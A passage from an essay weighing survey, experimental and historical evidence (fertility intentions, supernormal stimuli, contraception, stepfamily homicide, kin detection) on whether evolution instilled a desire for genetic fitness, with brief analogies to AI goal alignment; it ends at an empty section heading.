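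Women born in the early 1970s had fewer children than they had intended, on average, in the United States and in all 19 European countries with comparable data. The gap was more than 0.6 children in Italy, Spain and Greece, where many of these women had grown up among large families but then faced high unemployment and had little access to childcare. Highly educated women usually fell furthest short. In Spain and Switzerland they had about 0.9 fewer children than they had intended in their late twenties, while the least educated women had about 0.3 fewer.

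The American gap of 0.25 is less than a quarter of the 1.1 we get by subtracting the current birth rate from Gallup's ideal. The two figures describe different generations, and American women now in their twenties may fall further short of the number of children they want than their mothers did. But much of the larger gap comes from comparing an opinion about families in general with the births of a single year.

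More women also remained childless than had intended to. In Austria, 5.8% of women in their early twenties intended to have no children, but 19.9% had none at about age 40. In Spain and Italy, about 22% had none, roughly 20 percentage points more than had intended to remain childless.

### Births people did not want

Averages like these don't show how many people had more children than they wanted. *The real fertility crisis* (2025), by UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, reports an online survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Among respondents aged 50 or over, 31% had fewer children than they considered ideal for themselves, 12% had more and 38% had the number they wanted. The rest did not know or would not say. If everyone who missed their ideal did so by one child, the average shortfall would be 0.31 − 0.12 = 0.19 children, even though 43% of people had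 more or fewer than they wanted.

The United States has one of the smallest gaps between intended and actual births, partly because unplanned births, especially to teenagers and less educated women, offset some of the births that other women wanted but never had.

Almost a third of UNFPA's respondents said they or their partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy. Some of these pregnancies ended in abortion, and others produced children whom the parents had wanted to have later. Pressure from other people also leads to unwanted births. According to UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025), nearly one in five respondents had been pressured to have children when they did not want to.

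Nater (2025), in *The “real fertility crisis”?*, argues that unintended births outweigh the shortfall worldwide, because two is the most commonly desired number and the world's birth rate is 2.2. But the most common answer is not the average. She reports that 38% of women in the survey wanted two children, 15% three, 11% four or more, 9% one and 8% none. If we count "four or more" as four, women who gave a number wanted an average of

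(0.38 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.11 × 4 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.81 = 2.1

If those who wanted four or more wanted five on average, the result is 2.3. The world's birth rate lies between these figures, so the survey doesn't show which problem is larger.

An unwanted child adds as much to a parent's genetic fitness as a wanted one. But we should leave unwanted births out when we judge people's motives, because the parents were trying to have fewer children than they had.

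### Why people fall short

UNFPA asked roughly 10,000 people who had or wanted children what had led them, or was likely to lead them, to have fewer than they first wanted. Respondents could choose several reasons.

| Reason | All 14 countries | South Korea | Sweden | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial limitations | 39% | 58% | 19% | 38% | 32% |
| Unemployment or insecure work | 21% | 26% | 5% | 17% | 16% |
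| Housing | 19% | 31% | 6% | 15% | 14% |
| No suitable partner | 14% | 10% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| Partner wanted fewer | 13% | 13% | 9% | 19% | 19% |
| Change of heart | 13% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 17% |
| Infertility or difficulty conceiving | 12% | 12% | 10% | 16% | 14% |

Money is the most common reason people give, but it can't simply mean that they are too poor to keep another child alive. Nigerians are much poorer than South Koreans, yet at the time of the survey they were having more than five times as many children and mentioned money less often. When South Koreans say they cannot afford a child, many probably mean they cannot afford one along with the home and schooling they think a child should have. For these people, lack of money is partly an obstacle and partly a result of wanting other things too.

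People's explanations may also be excuses, but some evidence doesn't depend on them. Spéder and Bálint compared European countries and found that people were more likely to carry out short-term plans to have a child where jobs were stable, inflation was low and the welfare state was strong. This suggests that economic insecurity prevents some births that people want.

Whether people have as many children as they want also depends on finding a partner. UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) reports a survey of 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Among those aged 25 to 39 who wanted to marry or live with a partner, 30% of men and 19% of women were single and not dating. The sample does not represent any country's population, and in poorer countries internet users tend to be better off than other people.

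The 2025 survey did not list starting too late among its 14 reasons, though it may have led to several of the others. A woman who finishes her training at 30, meets her partner at 36 and has trouble conceiving at 39 could reasonably choose infertility, money or the lack of a partner. None of these answers would show that she had given up children for a career, and she may have expected to have both.

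### People who want no children

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. He takes the other 78%, who either had children or wanted them, as evidence of a strong desire for children that is separate from the desire for sex.

The figure comes from *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults* (Neal and Neal, 2022), which used a survey of 1,500 adults in Michigan. Interviewers asked whether people had ever had children, whether they planned to and, if not, whether they wished they had or could have them.

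| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Parents, including step-parents and adoptive parents | 49.6% |
| Plan to have children | 9.6% |
| Wish they had or could have children | 5.7% |
| Do not know whether they will have children | 9.9% |
| Do not plan to, and do not know whether they wish they had | 3.6% |
| Do not want children ("childfree") | 21.6% |

Sotala quotes the 22% childfree figure correctly, but his 78% includes people who were unsure. Only 65% had children, planned to have them or wished for them. Even 65% may overstate how many people want children, since some parents never wanted them. His broader point still holds, because people who have or want children outnumber the childfree by three to one. But these figures cover only Michigan. In the 14 countries UNFPA surveyed, only 7% of men and 8% of women wanted no children.

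The same researchers repeated the Michigan survey in 2022 and got a similar result. Neal and Neal (2023), in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults: Replication and extensions*, found that 20.9% of adults were childfree (23.8% of men and 18.2% of women). Adults under 40 were no more likely to be childfree than older ones. This doesn't rule out a rise across generations, because many of the younger adults had not yet decided whether they wanted children.

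National surveys do show an increase. *MSU study finds number of those who never want children is growing* (DeJong, 2025) reports the Neals' analysis of seven rounds of a survey covering 80,000 Americans. Among people without children, the share who did not want any rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2023, while the share who planned to have them fell from 79% to 59%. These are percentages of non-parents, so they cannot be compared directly with Sotala's 22% of all adults. In the first Michigan survey, childfree people made up 43% of non-parents, partly because it included people too old to be planning children. Pew Research Center's *Growing share of childless adults in U.S. don't expect to ever have children* also reports a rise since 2018, but it measures expectations, and people who don't expect to have children may still want them.

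Researchers disagree about how much childlessness is voluntary. In Michigan, childfree people outnumbered those who wished they had children by almost four to one. Yet the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, estimates that about 75% of American women past their reproductive years who have no children are childless against their wishes. In UNFPA's 2026 survey, 72% of childless women and 79% of childless men aged 35 to 39 still wanted to be parents (*New data show barriers to partnering and parenting*, 2026).

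The surveys cover different groups, but timing probably matters too. Someone who wanted children at 25, never found a partner and was content without children at 55 would count as childfree in Michigan, though her childlessness was not originally a choice. About 30% of childfree people there who could say when they decided said it was in their thirties or later. Most of the others said they decided in their teens or twenties, but this group leaves out people who made the same decision and later became parents.

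### Do ideals follow local norms?

There is some evidence that people give the family size that is normal where they live, and if they do, we can learn little from their answers about any deeper desire. At a United Nations briefing on the 2026 survey, the agency's Alessio Cangiano said that three or four children was the most common ideal in much of sub-Saharan Africa, but two was the most common everywhere else. He considered this fully consistent with how far each region had moved towards low birth rates. In the United States, the average ideal in Gallup's polls stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 children from 1936 to 1967 and then fell to 2.8 by 1973, which is too fast for evolved desires to have changed.

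But the number of children people consider ideal does not always follow the number that people around them have. About 40% of South Koreans in UNFPA's 2025 survey wanted two children, though women there have fewer than one on average. The share of Americans who consider one or two children ideal fell from 57% in 2011 to 44% in 2025, even though births were also falling. People may learn their ideals from the families they grew up among. If so, the gap between desired and actual family size in South Korea could eventually close without any rise in births, because the next generation would want fewer children.

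Whatever their origin, these wishes are modest. The next table compares the 2025 American rate of 1.57 births per woman with three benchmarks for how many children people can raise. It also shows how much of each gap would close if women averaged the 2.22 children that the earlier American generation intended, or the 2.7 that Gallup's respondents think ideal.

| Benchmark | Births per woman | Gap closed at 2.22 | Gap closed at 2.7 |
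|---|---|---|---|
| United States in 1960 | 3.65 | 31% | 54% |
| American Amish | 6 | 15% | 26% |
| Hutterite wives around 1950 | 10 | 8% | 13% |

Unfulfilled wishes could thus explain a good part of the difference from 1960, but only a small part of the difference from groups that have as many children as they can. Few people want families of that size. In Gallup's survey, 4% of respondents considered five or more children ideal.

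People may already have limits on money and time in mind when they name an ideal, so a couple who say two might want four without those limits. Even so, the answers fit a desire to be a parent much better than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Two children can fully satisfy a desire to be a parent, but someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would want a third child too, unless they expected it to reduce the number of their later descendants.

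Sotala's claim that most people still want children is therefore compatible with leogao's claim that the old desires now lead to fewer births. Wanting two children would have been enough to keep people reproducing when they had little control over how many more they had.

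## What do contraception and supernormal stimuli reveal about human motives?

Besides surveying people about what they want, researchers can study evolved drives in cases where something new has separated a cue from the benefit that used to come with it. They can then see whether an animal or person pursues the cue or the benefit.

### Gull chicks and beer bottles

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks offered a series of models pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue it imitates.

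Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it statistically in a related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She added the rod's features one at a time to a model of an adult gull's head.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Thinner bill | 10.5 |
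| Longer bill | 11.1 |
| Redder bill | 13.9 |
| Bill with three white stripes | 17.1 |
| The rod, with all four features | 20.9 |

The four features added a total of about 11 pecks when tested separately, close to the 10.5 added by the rod combining all four. The chicks seem to react to each feature and add up the reactions, without checking whether the object is a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the striped rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from below. But when Ross-Smith showed chicks a bill from that angle, they pecked it no more than the ordinary one. She found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles the reddish, segmented worms parents bring up for young chicks. She could not rule out that the preference is a useless by-product of the chick's nervous system. On either account, chicks show the preference only when somebody makes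 a striped rod, so selection has not acted against it.

A chick that pecks at a rod wastes a little energy, but male Australian jewel beetles can die trying to mate with empty beer bottles. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males doing this at Dongara in Western Australia in September 1981. Crew explains in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that the brown glass shines like the large, flightless females, and the dimples at the base of the bottle reflect light like the bumps on their wing cases. A first-hand account, *Beetles on bottle* (2011), calls the bottles "super females". When Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted bottles in all. Bottles of other colours attracted none. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their remark that the beetles "did not leave unless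 displaced by us". Some males fell off with heat exhaustion, and ants dismembered others.

The beetles were still interested in mating. They were attracted to large, brown, shiny, dimpled things, and only females fit that description until people began dropping bottles in the bush.

### Ultra-processed food

Food provides the strongest human evidence, because researchers have run controlled experiments. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed, matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet,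 people ate an average of 508 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms. They lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

Hall's participants ate more of one diet than the other, but *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that they rated the two as equally pleasant. The result is therefore not a clear human version of the striped rod, which gull chicks plainly preferred.

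Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the most important cause was probably energy density, or calories per gram. Manufacturers remove water from food to preserve it, so each bite contains more energy. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the meals without the drinks and found 1.96 calories per gram in the ultra-processed food that people ate and 1.08 in the unprocessed food. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight, much of it fruit and vegetables.

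Brunstrom and colleagues also found something closer to a supernormal stimulus. People find foods that get about half their energy from fat and half from carbohydrate, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods with the same number of calories that contain mostly one or the other. The ultra-processed lunches and dinners were nearer to an even mix, and people ate more calories at meals with such a mix.

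The effect depends on which foods are served. A trial in England, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, put 55 overweight adults on an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed national nutrition advice. Participants lost about 1% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the minimally processed one. The 2026 review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* notes that such trials are still small and short.

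Hall's trial supports the early steps of Yudkowsky's path from chocolate to fewer children, since it shows that modern food can make people eat more than they need and gain weight. It doesn't support the later steps, because the researchers measured calories and weight, and nobody can work out how many children a person will have from those. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could, so a modest loss of fertility may not reduce the number they have.

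### Pornography and pets

Pornography is plausibly a supernormal stimulus, but the case rests mostly on resemblance. Naked bodies and sexual behaviour used to be signs of an actual partner, and a screen can now show more of them in an hour than a forager would have seen in years. Viewers respond even though they know no partner is there.

Pornography lowers someone's fitness only if it replaces sex that would have led to a birth, or keeps them from finding a partner. If a couple use contraception, having sex less often doesn't reduce the number of children they have. One could look for an effect by comparing births in places that got fast internet at different times, as La Ferrara and colleagues did with television in Brazil, but the internet also changes much else. Francesco Billari and colleagues found in 2019 that broadband access raised births among highly educated German women, apparently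 because it helped them combine work and motherhood.

The evidence on pets has a similar gap. The biologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that large eyes, a round head and a small face prompt adults to look after infants. Many dogs and cats share these features, and their owners spend time and money on them that could have gone to a child. But a person may get a dog because she has no children, in which case the dog did not reduce her fitness. A correlation between pets and small families would not show which came first. A better test would compare births among tenants whose landlords forbid pets with births among similar tenants who are allowed to keep them.

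### Resisting an appetite

Unlike a beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle, people can recognize that a supernormal stimulus has misled them, and many then try to resist it. Dieters, for example, know that their hunger is a poor guide to what they need, but most find it hard to ignore for long.

Drugs such as semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, act on appetite itself. John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who took it for 68 weeks lost about 15% of their body weight, compared with 2.4% for those who took a placebo. Many users say they think about food much less. Trial participants who stopped taking it regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year, so the drug had suppressed the drive to eat without removing it.

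These drugs complicate Soares's claim that people would not rewire their enjoyment of food. Millions of people have chosen to weaken their desire for food, which shows that they don't always defend an evolved drive when they could change it. But they generally do it for the sake of other proxies for fitness, such as health, comfort or appearance. Even a woman who loses weight to conceive usually wants a baby rather than a larger share of the gene pool.

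### The argument from contraception

Contraception separates sex from reproduction but, unlike a supernormal stimulus, does not strengthen the cue. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that people enjoy sex whether or not it can lead to offspring, and that they have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms. Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to babies. People kept having sex even after they learned of this connection and invented ways to break it.

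Contraception is better evidence about motives than any supernormal stimulus, because people who use it are not making a mistake. A male beetle trying to mate with a bottle might leave to look for a female if it could tell the difference. A couple who use a condom know they are preventing conception, so they are not having sex on that occasion to have children.

The argument is weaker evidence about whether people want children at all, because most couples use contraception for part of their lives and have children in another part. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible might even use it to space births safely, but twenty years of contraception after a second child is much harder to explain that way.

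### Infanticide and neglect

Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the history behind the argument. He says people could limit their families long before modern contraceptives, because parents have always been able to kill or abandon a newborn. He also argues that the desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. Babies need years of care and die if neglected, so parents must also have wanted to keep them alive. He thinks selection gave people at least three separate desires: to have sex, to have children, and to protect children, including other people's. On his account, these have always competed with other desires, and modern parents still weigh them as earlier parents did.

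Sotala's figures come from a textbook, *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births (38%) ended in infanticide. Sotala quotes the book correctly, but neither number shows that foragers kept their families as small as modern ones. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's study of the Ache found that women had about eight births each when the group lived in the forest. If a fifth of those children were killed, more than six per woman remained. Many of the victims had also lost a parent, so the killings were not simply a way for couples to have only as many children as they wanted.

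The Ayoreo sample is small, and the textbook says that women often buried babies from brief affairs before they settled down with one man. That may have delayed the start of a family more than it reduced its final size. Even at a rate of 38%, with another quarter of the children dying young, women would have needed only

2.05 / (0.62 × 0.75) = 4.4 births

to replace themselves. The !Kung had nearly five.

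Infanticide can also raise a parent's fitness. Suppose a forager mother has two babies close together. If she tries to carry and feed both, each has a 30% chance of growing up, so she can expect 0.6 surviving children. If she abandons the younger, the older has a 70% chance, so she can expect 0.7. A bird can likewise raise more surviving young by laying fewer eggs. Parents in rich countries seldom face this tradeoff, since nearly all their children would survive.

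One critic of Sotala called infanticide just about the worst possible form of contraception, because the woman still bears the danger and physical strain of pregnancy. Sotala answered that he had not meant to equate the two.

Infanticide also differs from contraception in that it requires parents to act against their attachment to a baby. A newborn's cries, smell and looks prompt adults to protect it, and most parents become attached to it whether or not they planned it. With contraception, there is no baby to become attached to. Ancestral parents needed to love their children, as Sotala rightly says, but they didn't need to want a child beforehand, because sex would usually supply one. Couples today mostly have as many children as they decide to have, and a drive that starts only after a baby is born can't do much to influence that decision.

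This fits leogao's reply that the old drives now lead to fewer births. leogao bet that even foragers at least replaced themselves. Sotala gave the modern decline less weight, because most people still want children and birth rates have been falling for only a short time.

### Why people do not want fitness itself

None of this would matter if people simply wanted to spread their genes. Part of Yudkowsky's explanation for why they don't is that learning from rewards evolved long before abstract reasoning, and selection could not rebuild the whole system.

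Pope relies on a more specific explanation, that early humans had no concept of fitness. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on training AI systems, makes the same argument, that without this concept the genome had no "knob" that selection could turn to make people value genetic fitness more.

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen objected that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. That number would have been a very good proxy for fitness, and they could understand it without genetics. The Uppsala data support him, since the number of grandchildren there predicted estimated fitness almost perfectly. Yet the desire for many grandchildren is weak or missing. Gillen reports that he would rather have a couple of grandchildren than none, but finds the thought of 100 worse, and that his love of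 reading guides his daily life far more. He thinks his fitness would be higher if his only motive were to have more grandchildren.

The essayist replied that people may have some desire for grandchildren, but that having the idea is only the first requirement. People must also use it in their plans and carry them out successfully, and genes must be able to strengthen the whole tendency. One of these later requirements may have failed for grandchildren. He conceded that, if so, his theory fits the evidence no better than several others.

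This concedes a lot, because the missing concept can explain why nobody in the Stone Age wanted their alleles to become more common, but not why people did not come to want as many grandchildren as possible.

Lack of time is not a good explanation either. If an allele gives its carriers a 1% advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Going from 1% of the population to 99% requires the ratio to grow 9,801 times, which takes

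ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924 generations

or about 26,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. So either no available mutation produced a strong desire for grandchildren, or the desire did not pay.

Gillen suggests reasons of both kinds. Genes affect goals only through the growth of a brain, and some goals may be very hard to produce through small genetic changes. Adults in some populations can digest milk because a mutation kept an existing gene switched on, but there may be no comparable switch for valuing grandchildren. Alternatively, long-range planning may have taken more time and intelligence than it was worth. A young woman deciding whom to befriend could hardly calculate the effect on births 40 years later. She might do better if she enjoyed having loyal friends than if she tried to make that calculation.

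Both reasons are plausible. The second has the additional advantage that when sex led to babies without planning, a wish for many grandchildren would have added little to what existing drives achieved.

### Is status an exception?

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that selection has instilled at least one abstract goal, social status. The signs of high status differ enormously between cultures, from military success to academic citations, yet people everywhere learn to recognise them. Some spend decades pursuing a career that did not exist when the human brain evolved. Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual tastes, which respond to visible features such as smooth skin. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive. Status has no fixed set of features, and people seek it even on internet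 forums where they never see one another's faces.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, the forum that hosted this discussion, replied that status was a proxy for fitness, not the target of selection, and guessed that it is now only weakly related to reproductive success. He added that anyone can find some consistent pattern in a creature's goals after it has evolved, but that this doesn't show the process could have produced a goal chosen in advance. Tyre agreed that an AI that ended up devoted to the wrong proxy would not be a success. He later called his original post badly written and defended a narrower claim, that selection can attach motivation to an abstract idea as well as to sights and tastes.

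Byrnes proposes that the brain produces a reward when a person senses that someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. Faces and voices trigger this reward at first, and similar situations, such as receiving a message online, trigger it later. He thinks this mechanism would not work for an arbitrary concept such as inclusive fitness, because it relies on a connection between the idea of one's own happiness and the idea of another person's. The reward may not match status precisely either. If people become attached to flattering digital companions, they will feel approved of without gaining any standing among other people.

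He also distinguishes two senses of "concept". An observer can describe a pattern in what people pursue and call it status, although no single idea of status in their brains guides them. As a test, another commenter noted that he did not look for someone to groom him after learning that being groomed is a mark of rank among some primates. People seem to want the particular kinds of regard that humans give one another, and "status" may simply describe those.

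Tyre's example therefore shows that selection can produce desires for more than simple sensations, but not that it could have produced a desire for fitness. People get feedback on whether others approve of them many times a day, but they find out how many grandchildren they have only after decades.

People who study for ten years to enter a respected profession show that humans can pursue distant, abstract goals, so a general inability to do so can't explain why modern families are small. Hardly anyone makes a comparable effort to have many descendants.

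## Do people favour kin as inclusive fitness predicts?

People who make little effort to have many children could still spread their genes by helping relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts that, other things being equal, people will sacrifice more for closer relatives and for relatives with a better chance of having more children. For example, a man should sacrifice more for a 25-year-old sister than for a cousin of the same age or a 60-year-old sister.

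How people should divide help among relatives to maximise their inclusive fitness depends on how much each extra bit of help adds to a relative's fitness, so the best division need not be proportional to relatedness. Suppose a woman has £90,000 to leave to a son (r = 1/2) and a niece (r = 1/4), who are equally likely to have children. If every extra pound adds the same amount to an heir's fitness, she should leave it all to her son. If each doubling of a legacy adds the same amount, she should leave him £60,000 and the niece £30,000. Nobody knows how the size of a legacy affects the number of children an heir has, so researchers can test whether closer relatives get more, but not whether the difference is as large as inclusive fitness predicts.

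### Wills and a painful posture

In 1987 Martin Smith, Bradley Kish and Charles Crawford published a study of the wills of 552 men and 448 women in Vancouver. According to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, relatives with a relatedness of 1/2 received 46% of the money, those with 1/4 received 8%, and those with 1/8 received less than 1%. Children received 38.6% and siblings only 7.9%, although both have a relatedness of 1/2. This fits the second part of the prediction, because a person's children are usually younger than their siblings and have more of their reproductive lives ahead of them.

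Custom could produce the same pattern. *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* notes that the study did not control for the heirs' ages, and that strong norms influence whom people name in a will. The timing of bequests also fits the theory badly. Someone who dies at 80 typically has children of about 50, who will have few or no more children. A grandchild of 22 is half as closely related but may have yet to start a family, so a parent trying to spread their genes would often leave their estate to grandchildren instead.

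People who leave property in a will give it up only when they die, and people can easily say they would help a relative. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, therefore asked people to bear pain. Participants sat against a wall without a chair for as long as they could, a position that becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer they held it, the more money the researchers paid to a person named in advance, who was either the participant or a relative living elsewhere.

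In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position. They held it longest for themselves, less long for parents and siblings, and less long still for relatives such as aunts and nephews. They held it for no less time for cousins than for aunts and nephews, and the men held it longer for cousins. A second experiment, with 40 London students, added a best friend and a children's charity. Effort again tended to rise with relatedness, though the students did not hold the position reliably longer for themselves than for a parent or sibling.

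Madsen and colleagues also tested Zulu participants in South Africa. They concluded that people in both cultures endured more for closer relatives, and that neither sexual attraction nor the hope of repayment explained this. Effort did not rise in a straight line with relatedness. The sums were tiny, with 100 seconds of effort earning an Oxford student's cousin £2. The payments did not lead anyone to have an extra child, so the experiment tests whether people will suffer for kin, but not whether the offspring gained outnumber those lost.

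Other studies had similar results. MIT Sloan (2022) reports that Moshe Levy and a colleague found strong support for Hamilton's rule in people's choices about money involving relatives of different degrees. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) found that people travelled further to see closer relatives. Emotional closeness accounted for the difference among distant relatives, but people travelled further for parents, children and siblings than emotional closeness alone would predict.

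### Fathers and stepfathers

Stepfamilies allow a different test, because stepfathers often do the same work as genetic fathers. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) proposed that men look after children partly for the children's sake and partly for the sake of their own relationship with the mother.

| Child | Care can spread the man's genes through the child | Care can help his current relationship |
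|---|---|---|
| His own, with his current partner | Yes | Yes |
| His own, with a former partner | Yes | No |
| Current partner's child by another man | No | Yes |
| Former partner's child by another man | No | No |

On this model, men should do most for children in the top row and least for those in the bottom row. The model also explains why stepfathers help their stepchildren at all. Some birds behave similarly. According to *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* (Daly and Perry, 2022), male bluebirds sometimes feed a new mate's chicks, but less often than the chicks' own father would.

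Daly and Perry conclude that the average human stepparent also invests less than the average birth parent, but still invests something. They cite studies of American household spending by the economist Anne Case and her collaborators. Families with a stepmother spent less on the children's food and medical check-ups, while families with a stepfather spent less on large items such as tuition fees.

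Comparisons between families may partly reflect which men become stepfathers. *Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001) examined men in Albuquerque who had both genetic children and stepchildren with their current partner, and found that they invested similarly in both. This counts against the simple prediction that men invest more in children who are more closely related to them. An inclusive fitness model can accommodate the result, since treating the children unequally would cause conflict with their mother, but a model that fits both equal and unequal treatment is hard to refute.

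### Child homicide

The most disputed evidence concerns killing. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reasoned that parental love restrains anger, so children should be in more danger from adults who love them less. In *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination* (2001), they examined cases from 1974 to 1990 in which Canadian fathers or stepfathers beat a child under five to death. Genetic fathers committed 74 of these killings and stepfathers 55, although stepfathers were far less common.

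| Man living with the child's mother | Deaths per million children a year, genetic fathers | Deaths per million children a year, stepfathers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6 | 321.6 | 123 |
| Married | 1.8 | 70.6 | 40 |
| Unmarried | 30.6 | 576.5 | 19 |

The overall ratio is higher than either of the others because stepfathers were much more often unmarried, and unmarried men killed more often, whether they were stepfathers or genetic fathers. Ratios of 40 and 19 are still very large, but they depend on an estimate that only 10,000 Canadian children under five lived with a stepfather. If the true number were 30,000, all the ratios would fall by about two thirds.

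In 2000 Hans Temrin and his colleagues reported that stepchildren in Sweden were at no greater risk of being killed than other children. Daly and Wilson replied that Temrin's group had overlooked age. Few babies have a stepparent, but the victims are disproportionately very young, so comparing children of all ages together hides the danger. For Swedish children aged one to four, Daly and Wilson calculated yearly rates of 31.7 killings per million for stepparents and 3.8 for genetic parents, though the stepparent rate is based on only four deaths.

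Temrin (2024) returned to the question in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, which examined 174 children under 15 whose fathers or stepfathers killed them between 1965 and 2009. This time stepchildren were overrepresented. Their risk was about twice that of children living with both genetic parents, and among children under five it was almost six times as high. But children living with a single genetic father had the highest risk, so relatedness alone does not explain the differences in risk.

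Many of the killings also had little to do with anger at a child. Some men, for example, killed their children and themselves after a separation. Only 17% of the victims whose circumstances were known died in a conflict with the killer, such as when a man tried to stop a baby crying. Among these victims, only stepchildren were overrepresented, with about eight times the risk of children living with both genetic parents.

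Stepfathers might simply include more violent men. In the Swedish population, 7.8% of stepfathers had a record of violent crime, compared with 3.5% of fathers living with their children and the children's mother. Suppose that only men with such records ever killed a child, and that they were equally dangerous in both groups. Stepchildren would then face

7.8 / 3.5 = 2.2

times the risk. That would be enough to explain the twofold difference overall, but not the eightfold difference in conflicts. The eightfold figure rests on only eight stepchildren, however, and criminal records miss many violent men.

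In England and Wales, stepfathers killed young children at a higher rate than genetic fathers did, but the difference shrinks with better data. *Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2018) used records from 2000 to 2015 and found that children under five were about 16 times as likely to be killed by a stepfather as by a genetic father. However, the police had counted some mothers' boyfriends who lived elsewhere as stepfathers, and the population surveys had not. Counting only men who lived with the child reduced the ratio to 11. Adjusting for the men's ages reduced it to about 6, because stepfathers were younger and young men killed more often. Children aged five and over were no more likely to be killed by a resident stepfather than by a resident genetic father.

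Comparing children within the same home avoids some of these problems. Daly and Wilson cite three North American samples of abusive families that included both stepchildren and children of the current couple. The abuser singled out the stepchildren in 38 of the 42 families. I think stepparenthood probably increases the risk to young children, though by much less than a hundredfold.

Even at the Canadian rate, fewer than one stepchild in 3,000 died this way each year. Daly and Perry consider the killings a by-product of weaker affection, since a man who kills his partner's child probably lowers his own fitness. Many stepfathers spend years supporting a child who carries none of their distinctive genes.

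### How people recognise kin

Nobody can see relatedness, so people need cues to it. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people identify siblings by two cues. One is seeing their own mother care for a newborn. Only older siblings can have this cue, because a younger child had not been born when the older one was a baby. The other is the number of years two children live together while their parents look after them.

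The researchers tested this in several samples totalling more than 600 people. In one sample, 154 students reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants rated their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong they considered incest between other people.

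Among people without the newborn cue, those who had lived longer with a sibling were more generous to that sibling and more averse to incest. Among older siblings, the newborn cue mattered more than years of living together. Its correlation with generosity fell from 0.32 to 0.22 after adjustment for years together, while the correlation between years together and generosity fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after adjustment for the newborn cue.

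These are correlations, and the newborn cue includes a belief about kinship, because the researchers counted it as present only if a person was certain of sharing a mother with the sibling. But the cue still predicted generosity after they adjusted for such beliefs. Years together also predicted generosity and sexual aversion towards siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

The same cues can misfire, as they did for the unrelated kibbutz children described earlier. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. This could have other causes, such as a wish to meet someone new. Arranged marriages are better evidence, because the couple marry whether or not they are attracted to each other. Lieberman and colleagues note that where families raised a girl alongside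 her future husband, the couples had fewer children and more divorces and affairs. A mechanism that normally protects fitness by preventing incest thus lowered the fitness of people who weren't related.

### Kinship without genealogy

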